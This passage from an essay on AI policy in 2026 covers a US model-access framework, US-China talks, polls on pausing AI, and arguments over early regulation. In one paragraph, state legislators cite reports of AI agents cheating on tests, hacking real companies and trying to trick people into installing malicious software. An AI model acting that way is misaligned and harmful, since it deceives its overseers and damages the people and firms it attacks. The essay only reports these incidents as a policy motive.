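The administration nevertheless began to intervene. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims it. A government could take these steps without believing in AGI, since even if it expected AI to stop improving tomorrow, it would still want to know whether a new model could break into a power station. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what part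 forecasts played.

State legislators were more open about their reasons. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws cited reports from that summer of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They called this a warning shot. Their evidence came from existing systems, although they worried about what stronger ones might do.

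Talks between the United States and China have gone further than Trump's reply to Amodei suggested they would. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement mentioned this. An incident channel and a rule about weapons are useful at any level of AI capability, and neither would slow AI development. Fear of superintelligence may have brought the two sides together, but the published results don't show it.

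The clearest example of a politician repeating AI companies' forecasts is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In May 2025 she said that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that the Commission now expected it in 2026. A group of scientists who had seen the Commission's evidence later asked her to retract this. The evidence relied on statements by the heads of American technology companies, including Amodei and Altman. There is little sign, however, that her policy depended on the forecast. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, and could have made the case just as well by citing the pandemic or the war in Ukraine.

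### Do people want a pause?

Polls generally find more support than opposition for pausing or restricting AI development, but the numbers depend on the wording. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov found about 60% support at around the same time, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral question might explain the difference. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for this and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so other pollsters' results deserve more weight.

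All of these polls predate the 2026 break-ins, which may have increased support for a pause. The pause in their questions also required no sacrifice from respondents, and some supporters might change their minds if it meant waiting three more years for a cancer drug.

Polls about pausing AI don't show when people expect AGI. Job losses worry Americans more than most other effects of AI, and a person can want a pause for that reason while thinking AGI is fifty years away. Politicians read too much into these polls when they cite them as evidence that the public shares AI builders' expectations.

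### Does planning for AGI crowd out other problems?

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues objected to the 2023 pause letter because it focused on hypothetical dangers. They thought it ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. If legislators have time for only one AI bill a year, a bill about superintelligence may take the place of one about those problems.

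The best evidence on whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms is mildly reassuring. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This doesn't settle the question for legislators, who, unlike newspaper readers, have to ration their time among issues.

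The other complaint is that acting on short timelines gives more power to the companies that supplied the forecasts. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't trust him to restrain his own industry. Karpf notes that Amodei, despite his worries, didn't delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks, while an evaluator invited by the company can only complain.

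Albergotti thinks people like Clark and Amodei mean what they say, and he is probably right, but sincere people can still propose rules that happen to help them, so it is more useful to look at the rules. Mandatory risk reports and licensed testers would burden small companies more than Anthropic, but a 60-to-90-day wait on new frontier models would mostly burden the leaders, including Anthropic. Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm they carelessly cause. But in October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

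People who want to prepare early answer that governments are too slow to wait for proof. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that if companies and governments haven't laid the groundwork for cooperation by the time they need it, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. If a government needs two years to hire inspectors and agree on what they may see, starting now would make it ready just in time for AI research to become fully automated in 2028. If that didn't happen until 2038, the government would have paid for ten years of inspectors, but what happened at Hugging Face suggests they would still have had plenty of work during that time.

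Fist and Khan therefore favour measures that the country wouldn't much regret if the builders turned out to be wrong. Better security at AI companies easily meets that standard, and Gebru and Bender might well support stronger outside inspection too. People would regret a full pause more, since they would have given up new medicines and cheaper services for nothing if the danger was never close. The waiting period is easier to justify than it first appears, because it only stops companies from using their newest models to improve the next ones. If sceptics are right that AI adds little to AI research, the companies would lose very little by waiting.
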